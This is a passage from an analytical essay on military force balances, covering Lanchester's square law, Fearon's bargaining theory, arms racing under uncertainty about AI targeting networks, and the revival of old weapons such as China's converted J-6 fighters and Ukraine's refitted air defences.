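Another approach is to compare forces without using a single score. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall directed from 1973 to 2015, compared how two sides would fight, including their doctrine, training, supplies, command arrangements and long-term trends. Marshall also wanted to know how Soviet leaders judged the balance, because whether they felt deterred would depend on that judgement, right or wrong.

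Net assessment can in principle take account of software. An analyst can ask how a network would perform under jamming, or which headquarters it depends on, but evidence is hard to find, especially about China. The answers may also go out of date quickly. Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador who chaired United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that the technology seems to change about every six months, and a thorough net assessment can take longer than that to write. Gill also argued that military autonomy is less about separate, countable systems than about AI spreading through existing weapons.

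### A worked example: Lanchester's square law

How much can a hidden difference in quality matter? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat during the First World War that gives a rough idea. Suppose that side A has A units, each with effectiveness *a*, and side B has B units, each with effectiveness *b*. Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units multiplied by their effectiveness:

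dA/dt = −*b*B  and  dB/dt = −*a*A

It follows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

Suppose A has 100 modern units with an effectiveness of 1, and B has 140 older units with an effectiveness of 0.5. A's strength is 10,000 and B's is 9,800, so A narrowly wins. If B connects its units to a network that finds targets for them, and this raises their effectiveness to 0.8, B's strength becomes 15,680 and it wins easily. If A can then jam the network from the outset, B's effectiveness falls back to 0.5 and A wins again.

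| | B without a network, or jammed | B with a working network |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, A to B | 100 to 140 | 100 to 140 |
| Weapons multiplied by effectiveness | 100 to 70 | 100 to 112 |
| Strength under the square law | 10,000 to 9,800 | 10,000 to 15,680 |
| Result | A wins with about 14 units left | B wins with about 84 units left |

In every case, an inspector would count 100 units on one side and 140 on the other. A quality-weighted score would help only if the analyst knew whether B's effectiveness was 0.5 or 0.8. B wins at any effectiveness above about 0.51, so an error of 4 per cent could lead the analyst to name the wrong winner.

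The timing of the jamming matters too. Suppose B's network works when the battle starts and A disables it later. A can still win if it has lost two of its 100 units by then, but not if it has lost three. The margin is this small because the two sides are almost equal without the network. A commander on side A who understood this would want to jam the network at the start of the battle or earlier.

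Lanchester's law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, that effectiveness stays constant unless the analyst changes it, and that both sides fight to the end. Real armies use terrain, bring up reserves and usually retreat long before they run out of units. Analysts have fitted the law fairly well to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, but less well to Kursk and the Ardennes.

The law also fails when units fire into an area without seeing their targets. A larger force then gives the enemy more to hit, and strength rises only in proportion to numbers, as in the second row of the table. Under those conditions, B without its network would clearly lose, by 70 to 100. A network that tells units where to aim might therefore change both their effectiveness and the formula that applies. An outside analyst would also have to guess which formula to use.

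### How disagreement about strength can lead to war

War is costly, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the losses. Doubt about who would win therefore does not by itself explain why they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examined why governments sometimes fail to find such a settlement.

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 100, which they could divide. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take the whole territory. If both sides give A a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, from a war. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are *c*A and *c*B as shares of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p*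 + *c*B.

Now suppose that A estimates its chance of winning at 0.65, while B estimates its own at 0.60. A expects 55 from a war and B expects 50. Together they want at least 105, but the territory is worth only 100, so no peaceful division satisfies both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates sum to more than 1.2. Smaller disagreements only shrink the range. If the estimates were 0.60 and 0.55, a range of 5 would remain.

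The Lanchester example suggests how two competent military staffs might arrive at 0.65 and 0.60. B has tested its network in exercises and knows it works. A has secretly found a way to jam it. Each has a good reason for optimism that the other doesn't know about. If they shared what they knew, they ought to reach the same estimate and find a deal.

Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational governments. Each should realise that the other may have secrets, and doubt its own estimate accordingly. An explanation must also cover why they cannot clear up the disagreement by talking, which Fearon attributes to their reasons to mislead each other. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

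A simpler explanation is that the evidence is so complicated that analysts read it differently. Fearon accepts that this happens but classes it as a limit on rationality. AI networks seem likely to be hard to compare both because their owners keep them secret and because even experts disagree about how they would perform in a major war.

Fearon's example of a misjudged balance is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar and his advisers made no serious concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japanese leaders knew more than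 the Russians did about recent reforms in the Japanese army, and had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. They could not use this knowledge to persuade Russia, because the Russians had no reason to believe their claims and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A network can also shrink the bargaining range even when the two sides agree on each other's chances of winning. Suppose both know that A has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and jams B's network, but only 40 per cent if B attacks first. A will want more than 55 to refrain from attacking. B, whose chance is 60 per cent if it attacks first, will want more than 50. The total is again over 105. Fearon doubts that leaders often go to war for this reason alone, and notes that the advantages of striking first did not become a concern in July 1914 until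 late in the crisis. Such advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle by leaving less room for a deal.

### Why a state cannot simply prove its strength

B could try to correct A's estimate by demonstrating its network. A convincing demonstration would have to show how the network performs under attack, including which frequencies it uses, what happens when a link fails and which objects its software misidentifies as tanks. A's engineers could use this information to design better jamming, and B's effectiveness might fall below 0.8. A would have the same difficulty demonstrating its jammer, because B would then fix the weakness that the jammer exploits.

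Militaries have long kept details of their weapons secret, but exposure does more harm when the secret is in software. An enemy may be able to exploit a flaw in a program within days of learning about it, whereas an enemy who learns the thickness of a tank's armour may need years to build a better gun.

Statements alone prove little, because a weak government would make the same claims as a strong one. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

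Signals are more persuasive when they require a government to spend money or take a risk. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. These can show that a government is willing to fight, and some show that it has the equipment, but none shows that its software works. Mobilisation can also cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

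Fighting is the most convincing way to demonstrate what a force can do, and Fearon suggests that a rising state may sometimes seek a war partly to show that it is stronger than others think. Foreign governments presumably learned a good deal about Maven from the campaign against Iran, though less about how it would perform against mobile forces and heavy jamming.

Technical checks might one day let a state prove something about its AI without revealing the rest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers whether special hardware could let states verify that an AI system lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The paper cautions that designing tests that withstand deliberate cheating remains a difficult open problem, and that it is hard to list every worrying capability in advance. Proving that a network has a capability, and would keep it in wartime, seems even harder.

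The owner may not know how effective its network is either. A large network often can't be tested end to end, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a government could enter a confrontation unaware that an opponent had already broken into its systems. In the example above, B might sincerely believe its effectiveness is 0.8 when it is only 0.5.

### Arms racing and worst-case planning

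Military planners usually prepare for something worse than their best guess, because they expect to suffer more from underestimating an enemy than from overestimating it. In the earlier example, A cannot tell whether B's network works, so it prepares for an effectiveness of 0.8. B's strength would then be 15,680, and A needs 126 units instead of 100 to exceed it. B cannot be sure that its network will survive jamming, so it prepares for an effectiveness of 0.5 and needs 179 units against A's 126. A then needs 161 units to be safe if B's network works, and so on.

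Neither side plans to attack, but A wants to be able to win if the network works, and B wants to be able to win if it fails. No pair of force sizes satisfies both, so the race has no natural end. If both knew how effective the network really was, they could at least settle on forces of equal strength. Real budgets would stop the race at some point, and a government that is content to be able to inflict heavy losses on an attacker does not need to be sure of winning. But a wider range of plausible estimates of the network's effectiveness gives cautious planners on both sides a reason to ask for larger forces.

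Rumours can have the same effect, as Schörnig and Alwardt warned. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" helped to justify a large American build-up. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few. Photographs could settle the question because missiles stand on launch pads, but they can't show how good targeting software is, so belief in a software gap might last much longer.

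Gill, in *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*, notes that nuclear tests and missile launches gave Cold War rivals visible signs of each other's progress. Military AI produces few such signs, so each side has to guess and probably overestimates the other's capability. Gill expects states to respond disproportionately in what they develop and deploy. Favaro (2022), in *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability*, adds that the main danger in a crisis may come from uncertainty about new technology, combined with the politics of the moment, rather than from the technology itself.

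Guesses about capability easily turn into guesses about intentions. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) describes how this might happen with nuclear forces. One government may believe that new technology would make a first strike highly effective, and build up its forces in response. Its opponent may see these programmes and conclude that they are meant for a first strike, even if their purpose is defensive.

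A state may also go to war because it fears falling behind. If A expects B to have a much better network in two years, A may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's analysis, A's problem is that B will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and nothing B promises today can bind it. This can lead to war even if A doesn't expect B to attack later. Unlike the wars of mutual optimism described above, this kind can occur when both sides judge the balance correctly. Fearon thinks it has been more common than war over first-strike advantages. Fast improvements in software could make such shifts in power larger and more sudden, but they might also let the government that is behind catch up before a war seemed worthwhile.

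It is hard to say how far any of this has gone. Ellison and colleagues note that the Soviet Union spent roughly 15 to 17 per cent of its national product on its armed forces, while China spends just under 2 per cent. By that standard there is no Cold War-style arms race, but spending may be a poor guide if a cheap program can add as much strength as an expensive ship. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the effect of faster competition on the chance of a great-power war as "genuinely open". According to the paper, much depends on whether the technology favours attackers, whether states are racing or just modernising as they always have, and whether races tend to end in war or in stable deterrence.

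### Misjudgements before AI

Governments have long misjudged military balances for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2022 many Western officials expected Russia to capture Kyiv within days, and Russia evidently planned on the same assumption. Russia had far more tanks, aircraft and artillery, but Ukraine held the city, and Russian troops withdrew from the area after about five weeks. Observers have mostly blamed poor Russian planning, supply problems and a failure to foresee how hard Ukrainians would fight.

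Cases like this weaken the claim that AI has made force balances hard to judge, because the balances were already hard to judge before AI. The WEI/WUV scores never included morale or leadership either, and Lussier's ratios varied almost threefold depending on assumptions about politics and timing. Favaro warns against treating the present as uniquely complex, which tends to exaggerate today's problems and play down past ones.

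The evidence supports the modest claim that AI networks make the old problem of comparing forces worse. Training and morale usually change over months or years, and outsiders can pick up hints from exercises, deserters and small wars. Software can improve overnight, and a single successful cyberattack can disable it just as fast. An estimate that was right last year may therefore be wrong now, with no visible sign of the change. But no data show that networked forces surprise their opponents more often than other forces do.

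### Does uncertainty make leaders cautious?

Leaders who are unsure whether they would win a war may decide not to fight one. By this reasoning, Lussier's conclusion that neither alliance could be confident of victory was good news. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that the risks of AI might likewise make decision-makers more careful about where they use it.

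Fearon's model partly supports this view. If technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a draw less likely, governments that care most about survival should find war less attractive. Suppose that A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of winning the territory worth 100, but dislike risk so much that each would accept a guaranteed 40 instead of the gamble. After war costs of 10, war is worth 30 to each side, compared with 40 if they were indifferent to risk. The bargaining range doubles in width, from 20 to 40.

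Uncertainty therefore becomes dangerous when each side is optimistic about its own chances. If both sides are equally unsure, their estimated chances of winning still sum to 1 and they have plenty of room for a deal. Whether AI networks encourage optimism depends on psychology and organisations as much as on technology.

Gill's argument suggests that each side would be pessimistic about its chances in a war. If each overrates the other's AI, A might put its own chance of winning at 0.45 and B at 0.40. The estimates sum to 0.85, so the bargaining range is wider than if both were right. The error that drives an arms race would then make war less likely, at least until one side began to fear that its position would worsen with time. Writers who expect hidden capabilities to cause both arms races and overconfident attacks need to explain why governments would overrate their opponents in one case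 and themselves in the other.

One possible explanation is that the two errors occur at different times or in different offices. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and then, after some failures, trust it too little. Horowitz applies this to AI in nuclear forces, but it seems to fit conventional networks too. During the early "hype period", a government may be overconfident about its own network while its planners still ask for money to counter the enemy's. If so, the risk of war through optimism should be highest when networks are new and few commanders have seen them fail. The campaign against Iran, in which leaders apparently took fast targeting as a sign of victory, is consistent with this, but it is only one case.

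### Could AI improve intelligence about opponents?

AI may also help governments judge each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that very advanced AI might supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements and make fewer of the errors that distort human judgement. Current software for searching satellite images should already make it easier to count vehicles, follow exercises and notice when units move.

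Better counting does not solve the problem in the Lanchester example, because both sides already know that A has 100 units and B has 140. A would instead have to find out how B's network performs, perhaps by recording its radio traffic during exercises or by breaking into its computers. AI could well help with both. But A would then want to keep its findings secret, for the same reason it keeps its jammer secret.

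The effect on stability depends on which government learns what. If an overconfident government learns from intelligence that its opponent is stronger than it thought, a settlement becomes easier. If a government learns only of its opponent's weaknesses, an attack may look more attractive. Japan's excellent intelligence did not prevent war with Russia in 1904, because Russia remained as confident as before.

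## How older weapons regain value

Counting an opponent's old weapons is easy, but a government can still go wrong if it assumes that they are useless. Older systems are weapons of an earlier generation, whether in service, in storage or retired, that look inferior in a one-to-one comparison with modern ones. They can regain value in four ways:

- Other sensors can supply the targeting information that an old weapon lacks.
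- An autopilot or guidance kit can turn a retired vehicle into an uncrewed one.
- An old vehicle can act as a decoy, or use up interceptors that the defender cannot easily replace.
- New electronics and software can join an old gun or launcher to a newer radar or missile.

The best examples of older weapons regaining value come from the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, the war in Ukraine, and China's preparations near Taiwan. AI contributed heavily in some of these cases and not at all in others.

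### Targeting information from other sensors

Many old guns still shoot well enough, but their crews learn too late where the target is. Ukraine has worked on this problem while defending against Shaheds, slow propeller-driven attack drones that Iran designed and Russia now also builds.

*UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026), by NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), describes two Ukrainian microphone networks, Sky Fortress and Zvook. Software combines triangulation with AI to locate low-flying drones by their sound, and mobile crews with anti-aircraft guns receive the results on tablets. At $400 to $1,000 each, Sky Fortress's sensors, which number about 14,000, would cost $5.6 million to $14 million in total.

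These networks mainly give a gun crew more time to react. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second, so a crew that first hears it from two kilometres away has 40 seconds. A crew alerted when it is 20 kilometres away has nearly seven minutes, perhaps enough to drive to a better position. Defenders using these networks reportedly once brought down 80 of 84 drones, but that one result is weak evidence of their usual success rate.

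According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology outlet, mobile gun crews often know only a drone's sector or direction, so shooting it down depends partly on luck. Accurate fire needs a tracking radar near the gun.

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is an AI-controlled turret armed with the M2 Browning, a heavy machine gun that dates from between the world wars. According to Kyiv Post, the turret's developers told Ukrainian media that once it receives radar data, it finds the drone, calculates its path and fires without human help. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) puts the price at $150,000 and lists short range and bad weather as limits. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* describes another turret, in use by more than ten Ukrainian units by May 2026, that also aims by itself but fires only when an operator presses a button.

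Artillery can benefit from outside sensors without any AI. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* recounts how Azerbaijani drones found and tracked targets for guns and rockets in 2020. Azerbaijan's favoured rocket launcher, the Smerch, was a Soviet design from the 1980s, but with drones it worked well against Armenian tanks and air defences. People watched the drone video and picked the targets. Ukrainian crews of Soviet-era howitzers have worked in a similar way for years, getting coordinates from drone operators or the Delta network and using a tablet to calculate how to aim. AI can help to spot a vehicle in the video, but the aiming calculation uses ordinary ballistics.

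How much value an old weapon regains also depends on its target. The Kub, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system from the 1960s, was among Armenia's obsolete systems that failed in 2020. Azerbaijan's Turkish-made TB2 drones flew too high for it, and better targeting data would not have helped. In February 2026 Ukraine's air force said it had adapted the same system to shoot down Russian attack drones, which fly much lower. It did this with modern command-and-control equipment and new tactics, according to *Ukrainians modernise Soviet surface-to-air missile system for shooting down Shahed UAVs* (Konyk, 2026). The air force did not say whether AI was involved.

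### Retired aircraft without pilots

China has the largest known fleet of retired fighters converted for attack. They are J-6s, copies of the Soviet MiG-19 that entered Chinese service in the 1960s. J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, estimates that China has converted more than 500 of them to drones and stationed at least 200 at six air bases near the Taiwan Strait (Reuters, in Aaj News, *China stations jets-turned-drones at bases near Taiwan Strait, report says*, 2026). The Mitchell Institute's *J-6 Technical Data* lists a payload of about 500 kilograms for the drone and a combat range of about 680 kilometres, several times the width of the strait.

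This fleet needs little or no AI. Dahm expects the aircraft to behave more like cruise missiles than like remotely piloted drones. China displayed a converted J-6 at an air show in Changchun in September 2025. According to its display board, engineers had removed the cannons and added automatic flight controls and terrain-matching navigation. The converted aircraft first flew successfully in 1995. The Aviationist's *China’s Legacy J-6 Converted Into UAV Shown Publicly for the First Time* (2025) adds that a board at another Chinese show in 2018 presented plans to convert three other types of retired jet.

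Japanese research on satellite images supports part of this account. In *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower*, Aita (2026) found J-6s parked beside modern J-16 fighters at Longtian airfield, on the coast facing Taiwan. Many more J-6s stood at Baofeng, an inland airfield that stores retired aircraft, and Aita infers that it supplies the coastal airfields. Because China could also convert its retired J-7s and J-8s, Aita calls such fleets "latent capabilities lying in reserve".

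Aita presents this as a hypothesis. The Changchun board listed target practice as a second use for the converted J-6, and the mission of aircraft can't be determined from how they are parked. But target practice would be an odd reason to keep 200 of them at the bases closest to Taiwan.

Conversion can be slow. Boeing's programme to turn 127 F-16 fighters into target drones for the US Air Force took 15 years and delivered the last one in December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Marks Final Delivery of Converted QF-16 Target Drone to USAF* (2025). It converted an average of eight or nine aircraft a year. The Air Force wanted them for training and had no reason to hurry, and each can still carry a pilot. A country preparing for war could presumably convert aircraft faster with a simpler design.

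AI guidance kits might make conversions easier. They let a drone or missile navigate by analysing images from an ordinary camera, so jamming satellite navigation does not throw it off course. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes these kits as small, cheap and easy to move from one type of vehicle to another. American Tomahawk missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s.

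So far, the best-documented combat tests involve new vehicles. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian brigade testing AI navigation on a ground robot built during the current war. Using large fleets of retired vehicles with AI guidance is technically plausible, but nobody is known to have done so.

### Decoys

Azerbaijan's An-2 biplanes, a type that first flew in 1947, are the clearest case of an obsolete aircraft helping to defeat a modern weapon. In 2020 Azerbaijan had trouble finding Armenia's S-300s, long-range Russian anti-aircraft systems, because their crews hid them and kept the radars off. An official briefed on the campaign told Soylu (*Azerbaijan-Armenia conflict*) that engineers replaced the An-2s' pilots with remote-control kits. Each aircraft cost no more than $100,000. On radar the biplanes looked like military drones, so the Armenian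 crews switched on their S-300s to deal with them. Israeli-made Harop drones, which dive into their targets, then attacked the S-300s.

Two other accounts differ on how the biplanes flew, though neither involves AI. Defense Mirror's *Azerbaijan Used "Unmanned" Bi-planes to Locate Armenian Air Defence* (2020) relays a Russian report that pilots aimed them at Armenian positions, tied the controls in place with belts and parachuted out. An Armenian spokesperson said nobody had ejected from one that Armenian forces shot down.

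Azerbaijan lost few An-2 decoys. Footage showed about half a dozen being shot down in a week, according to Overt Defense's *Azerbaijan Reportedly Convert Ancient AN-2 Biplanes into Drones* (2020). Azerbaijan's president claimed that his forces destroyed seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and a radar. CSIS notes that these figures may be exaggerated, and it is unclear how many of the losses resulted from the decoys.

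### What it costs to stop an old attacker

China's J-6s could serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that their main task would be to exhaust Taiwan's air defences in the first wave of an attack. Peter Layton, a retired Australian air force officer, said that small interceptor drones of the kind Ukraine uses would be ineffective against the J-6s, which "would need a proper, expensive missile".

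The US Army's 2027 budget request includes $12.2 billion for 2,798 PAC-3 MSE missiles, the newest interceptors for the Patriot air defence system, or about $4.36 million each, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army reveals major missile air defense build-up in FY2027 budget*. Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that American practice is to fire at least two missiles at a target, so one attempted interception costs about $8.7 million.

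China has not published the cost of converting a J-6, but American prices give a rough idea. In 2021 Boeing received $49.7 million to convert about 15 F-16s, or about $3.3 million each, according to Military Aerospace's *Boeing to convert F-16 jet fighters to unmanned target drones* (2021). The contract's total later reached $318.7 million for 127 aircraft, or $2.5 million each, according to Military Aerospace's *Air Force asks Boeing to build uncrewed target drones*. Converting a J-6 to fly one way without a pilot should cost less.

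For comparison, most estimates put a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, as in OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). According to Phenomenal World (2026), these are rough guesses, and one analyst's figure was close to $80,000.

| Attacker | Cost of attacker | Defence | Cost of defence | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired jet, at American conversion prices | $2.5–3.3 million | Two PAC-3 MSE missiles | $8.7 million | About $3 |
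| Retired jet, at a tenth of the lower price | $250,000 | Two PAC-3 MSE missiles | $8.7 million | About $35 |
| Shahed | $20,000–50,000 | Two PAC-3 MSE missiles | $8.7 million | $174–436 |
| Shahed | $20,000–50,000 | Interceptor drones | About $1,560 | 3–8 cents |

The last row uses figures from Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian group that makes interceptor drones. It told reporters that it can build one for as little as $1,400 and that 90 per cent succeed, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*. Even if the real success rate were half that, the defender would spend far less than the attacker.

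By these numbers, a converted fighter has a much smaller cost advantage than a new cheap drone such as the Shahed. But the fighter flies several times as fast and carries a much bigger warhead, so it can force a defender to use good missiles where a Shahed would not.

Comparing prices also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. If a J-6 has a 20 per cent chance of destroying a radar worth $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so spending $8.7 million to prevent it makes sense. Running out of missiles is a more serious problem. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the American stock at about 2,000 Patriot missiles during the 2026 war with Iran, and the army expected only 172 more that fiscal year. Firing two at each of 200 J-6s would use 400 missiles, which is a fifth of the stock and more than two years of deliveries at that rate. This calculation only illustrates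 the scale of the problem, because fighters could shoot down some of the J-6s and Taiwan has missiles of its own.

States in the Persian Gulf have already come close to running out of Patriot missiles. Fox News reported an estimate by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, that Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriots in the war with Iran, and that the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had used about 75 per cent of theirs.

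### Old launchers with new missiles and radars

An old weapon may be obsolete because of one component, and replacing that component can make the weapon useful again. Ukraine inherited many Buk anti-aircraft launchers from the Soviet Union but was short of Soviet missiles for them, according to Army Recognition's *How Ukraine’s FrankenSAM project lets old Soviet air defense systems fire U.S. missiles*. American and Ukrainian engineers modified the launchers to fire the American Sea Sparrow, a missile designed for warships.

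In January 2024 a Ukrainian minister announced the first success of a FrankenSAM system, which had shot down a Shahed drone from nine kilometres away. By April 2026 one Ukrainian regiment claimed to have destroyed 105 aerial targets with its hybrid Buks. Three crews were operating them at the time, according to Litnarovych's *FrankenSAM Unleashed*. None of these accounts mentions AI.

Replacing the Buk's original missile with the Sea Sparrow shortens the system's range. The original reaches about 22 miles, while the naval version of the Sea Sparrow reaches about 12, according to TWZ's *Our best look at Ukraine’s FrankenBuk air defense system*. An operator with the callsign Chef said that he had not yet shot down a crewed aircraft with the hybrid, but that Russian pilots generally avoided areas with Buks. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s FrankenBuk air defense system combines Soviet Buk-M1 with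 Western Sea Sparrow* also quotes him asking for "many dozens more".

Ukraine has similarly refitted the Shilka, a Soviet armoured vehicle with four anti-aircraft guns. The Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive paid for new radars and digital fire control on 16 of them. The upgrade used ordinary digital electronics and cut the time needed to process a target from 18 seconds to 0.2, according to Militarnyi's *Come Back Alive Modernized 16 Shilka Anti-Aircraft Guns*. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour travels 900 metres in 18 seconds and 10 metres in 0.2, so the old equipment would have been using a badly outdated position.

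Refitting the 16 Shilkas took a year and cost 400 million hryvnias, or about $600,000 per vehicle. For the price of each refit, Ukraine could have bought four Sky Sentinel turrets, although a Shilka has more firepower and can drive itself to a new position. Militarnyi's *Modernized Shilkas from Come Back Alive Foundation Destroy their First Shaheds* reports that the refitted vehicles have since shot down their first Shaheds.

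Russia is doing much the same. In October 2025 it demonstrated automated turrets armed with the ZU-23-2, a twin-barrelled Soviet gun, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives Cold War Guns With DIY Tech to Hunt Ukrainian Drones*. Pictures suggest that one central system tracks the targets and assigns each to a gun (Militarnyi, *Russians Developed Automated ZU-23-2 to Counter Ukrainian Drones*). It is unclear how much of that system is AI. Udinmwen's *Russia transforms forgotten Soviet workhorses into airborne drone killers* (July 2026) reported that Russia was also equipping old Yak-52 and An-2 propeller aircraft to launch interceptor drones.

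An old type of missile can also regain value when it is mounted on a new vehicle. Kasapoglu reports in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that on 2 May 2025 a Ukrainian naval drone used modified Sidewinders to shoot down at least one Russian Su-30 fighter over the Black Sea. The Sidewinder is an air-to-air missile whose first versions date from the 1950s. An analyst who listed Ukraine's missiles and boats separately would probably not have counted them as a threat to fighter jets.

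### How much of this depends on AI

AI is clearly essential in only two of these cases, the microphone networks and the automatic turrets. Most of the others depend on radio control, autopilots, tablets or digital radars, and several of these technologies are decades old. The cases therefore support the second premise of the argument about stability well as a claim about networks and electronics, but much less as a claim about AI.

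AI's share could grow quickly because such weapons need only small AI models. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, note that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. Export controls on the most advanced chips would do little to stop anyone from adding such AI to an old gun.

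### What limits revival

Old weapons that must get close to the enemy have done badly. Armenia lost some 250 tanks in the 44 days of the 2020 war, according to *Strike Me Please* (Mitzer and Oliemans, 2021). Since 2022 Russia has taken thousands of Soviet tanks out of storage, including some T-62s and even T-54s, and mines, artillery and drones have destroyed large numbers of them. Adding a data link to an old tank does not improve its armour. Russia's newest tanks have also suffered heavy losses, so age is only part of the reason. Some Russian crews reportedly used their oldest tanks as artillery, firing from well behind the front while drones tracked where the shells fell. This fits the successful cases, in which the old weapon either works from a distance or is expendable.

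Ammunition and spare parts set another limit. Ukraine's hybrid Buks are useful only as long as the United States supplies missiles for them. Nobody makes new J-6s, so China could use its fleet only once, and every An-2 that Azerbaijan sent as bait was lost after one flight.

Jamming can make older weapons less useful again if they depend on radio links. In 2020 a Russian-supplied jammer disrupted Azerbaijan's drone operations, though only for four days. Terrain matching and camera-based navigation are less vulnerable to jamming because the aircraft needs no outside signal, but they work best against fixed targets. A J-6 fighter converted into a drone might hit a runway but miss a missile battery that had moved an hour earlier.

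Reusing older weapons also takes skilled people and engineering work. Shilkas and Buks still need trained crews, and even uncrewed jets need mechanics. Foster Ferguson, a former US Marine Corps maintenance commander, told Newsweek that a new sensor has to fit within an old aircraft's limits on weight, power and cooling. Testing, approval and time out of service can turn a cheap part into an expensive upgrade, and the original manufacturer may control the software or the repair data. In *The Future of Warfare Belongs to Old Drones With New Tricks*, Averre describes both these problems and a recent success, the TB2. Russian air defences had largely driven it from the front by mid-2023, but it has returned as a carrier for 16 smaller attack drones. It can release them from a safer distance and relay their signals.

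Newer weapons may do the job better than older ones. In Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds*, Ukrainian gun crews say that the most effective weapon against a modern attack drone is another drone. They still want to keep their machine guns as a backup for conditions such as heavy snow.

### Retired weapons and new cheap drones

Shaheds and small attack drones are newly built, unlike revived weapons, though writers often discuss them together because all of them let a cheap weapon threaten an expensive target. The number of Shaheds available next year depends on factories and parts, and it can keep rising. A country's stock of retired jets can only shrink, but it is available at the start of a war, when new production has hardly begun.

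Outsiders can count revived older weapons more easily than new cheap drones. Analysts can use satellite images of J-6 fighters on an airfield to set a reasonable upper limit on their number, but a factory that makes small drones may look like any other workshop. New cheap drones are probably the larger problem when estimating a force balance over several years, while revived weapons matter more when estimating the balance in the first days of a war.

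### Consequences for stability

Stored weapons form a reserve, but some can return to use much faster than others. A howitzer crew can start using a tablet within days. Refitting 16 Shilkas took a year, and converting 127 F-16s took 15 years. An analyst therefore has to ask what change each stored weapon would need to be useful, and whether its owner has already made that change in secret.

This kind of uncertainty gives cautious planners more to worry about. A planner on Taiwan's side could count China's retired J-6s as scrap, as 200 drones near the strait, as more than 500 drones in all, or as the first part of a fleet that will include J-7s and J-8s. The aircraft looks much the same from above in every case. In the Lanchester example, too, anyone could count the older units, but their effectiveness was disputed.

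The J-6s could also make a crisis more dangerous. The airfields nearest the strait are open to counter-attack, so Dahm expects China to launch all the drones in the first hours of an operation. If war looked likely, Taiwan and its allies would have a reason to strike the airfields before the drones took off, and Chinese commanders would have a reason to launch first. Two countries with multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos face the same pressure. Moving the drones inland or into hardened shelters would relieve some of that pressure.

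Ukraine's refitted guns and launchers have a different effect. They cannot seize territory and mostly raise Russia's cost of attacking. In the example of the divided territory, a settlement could give the attacker anything from 40 to 60. If revived air defences raise the attacker's cost of war from 10 to 25, the attacker should accept as little as 25, and the bargaining range grows from 20 to 35. A weak state can gain a real deterrent this way for little money.

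Improving an older weapon helps deter an attack only if the attacker knows about the improvement beforehand. A government that refits its old launchers in secret may fight better than expected, but the refit will not have prevented the war. Publicizing the improvement, however, gives the attacker time to look for countermeasures.

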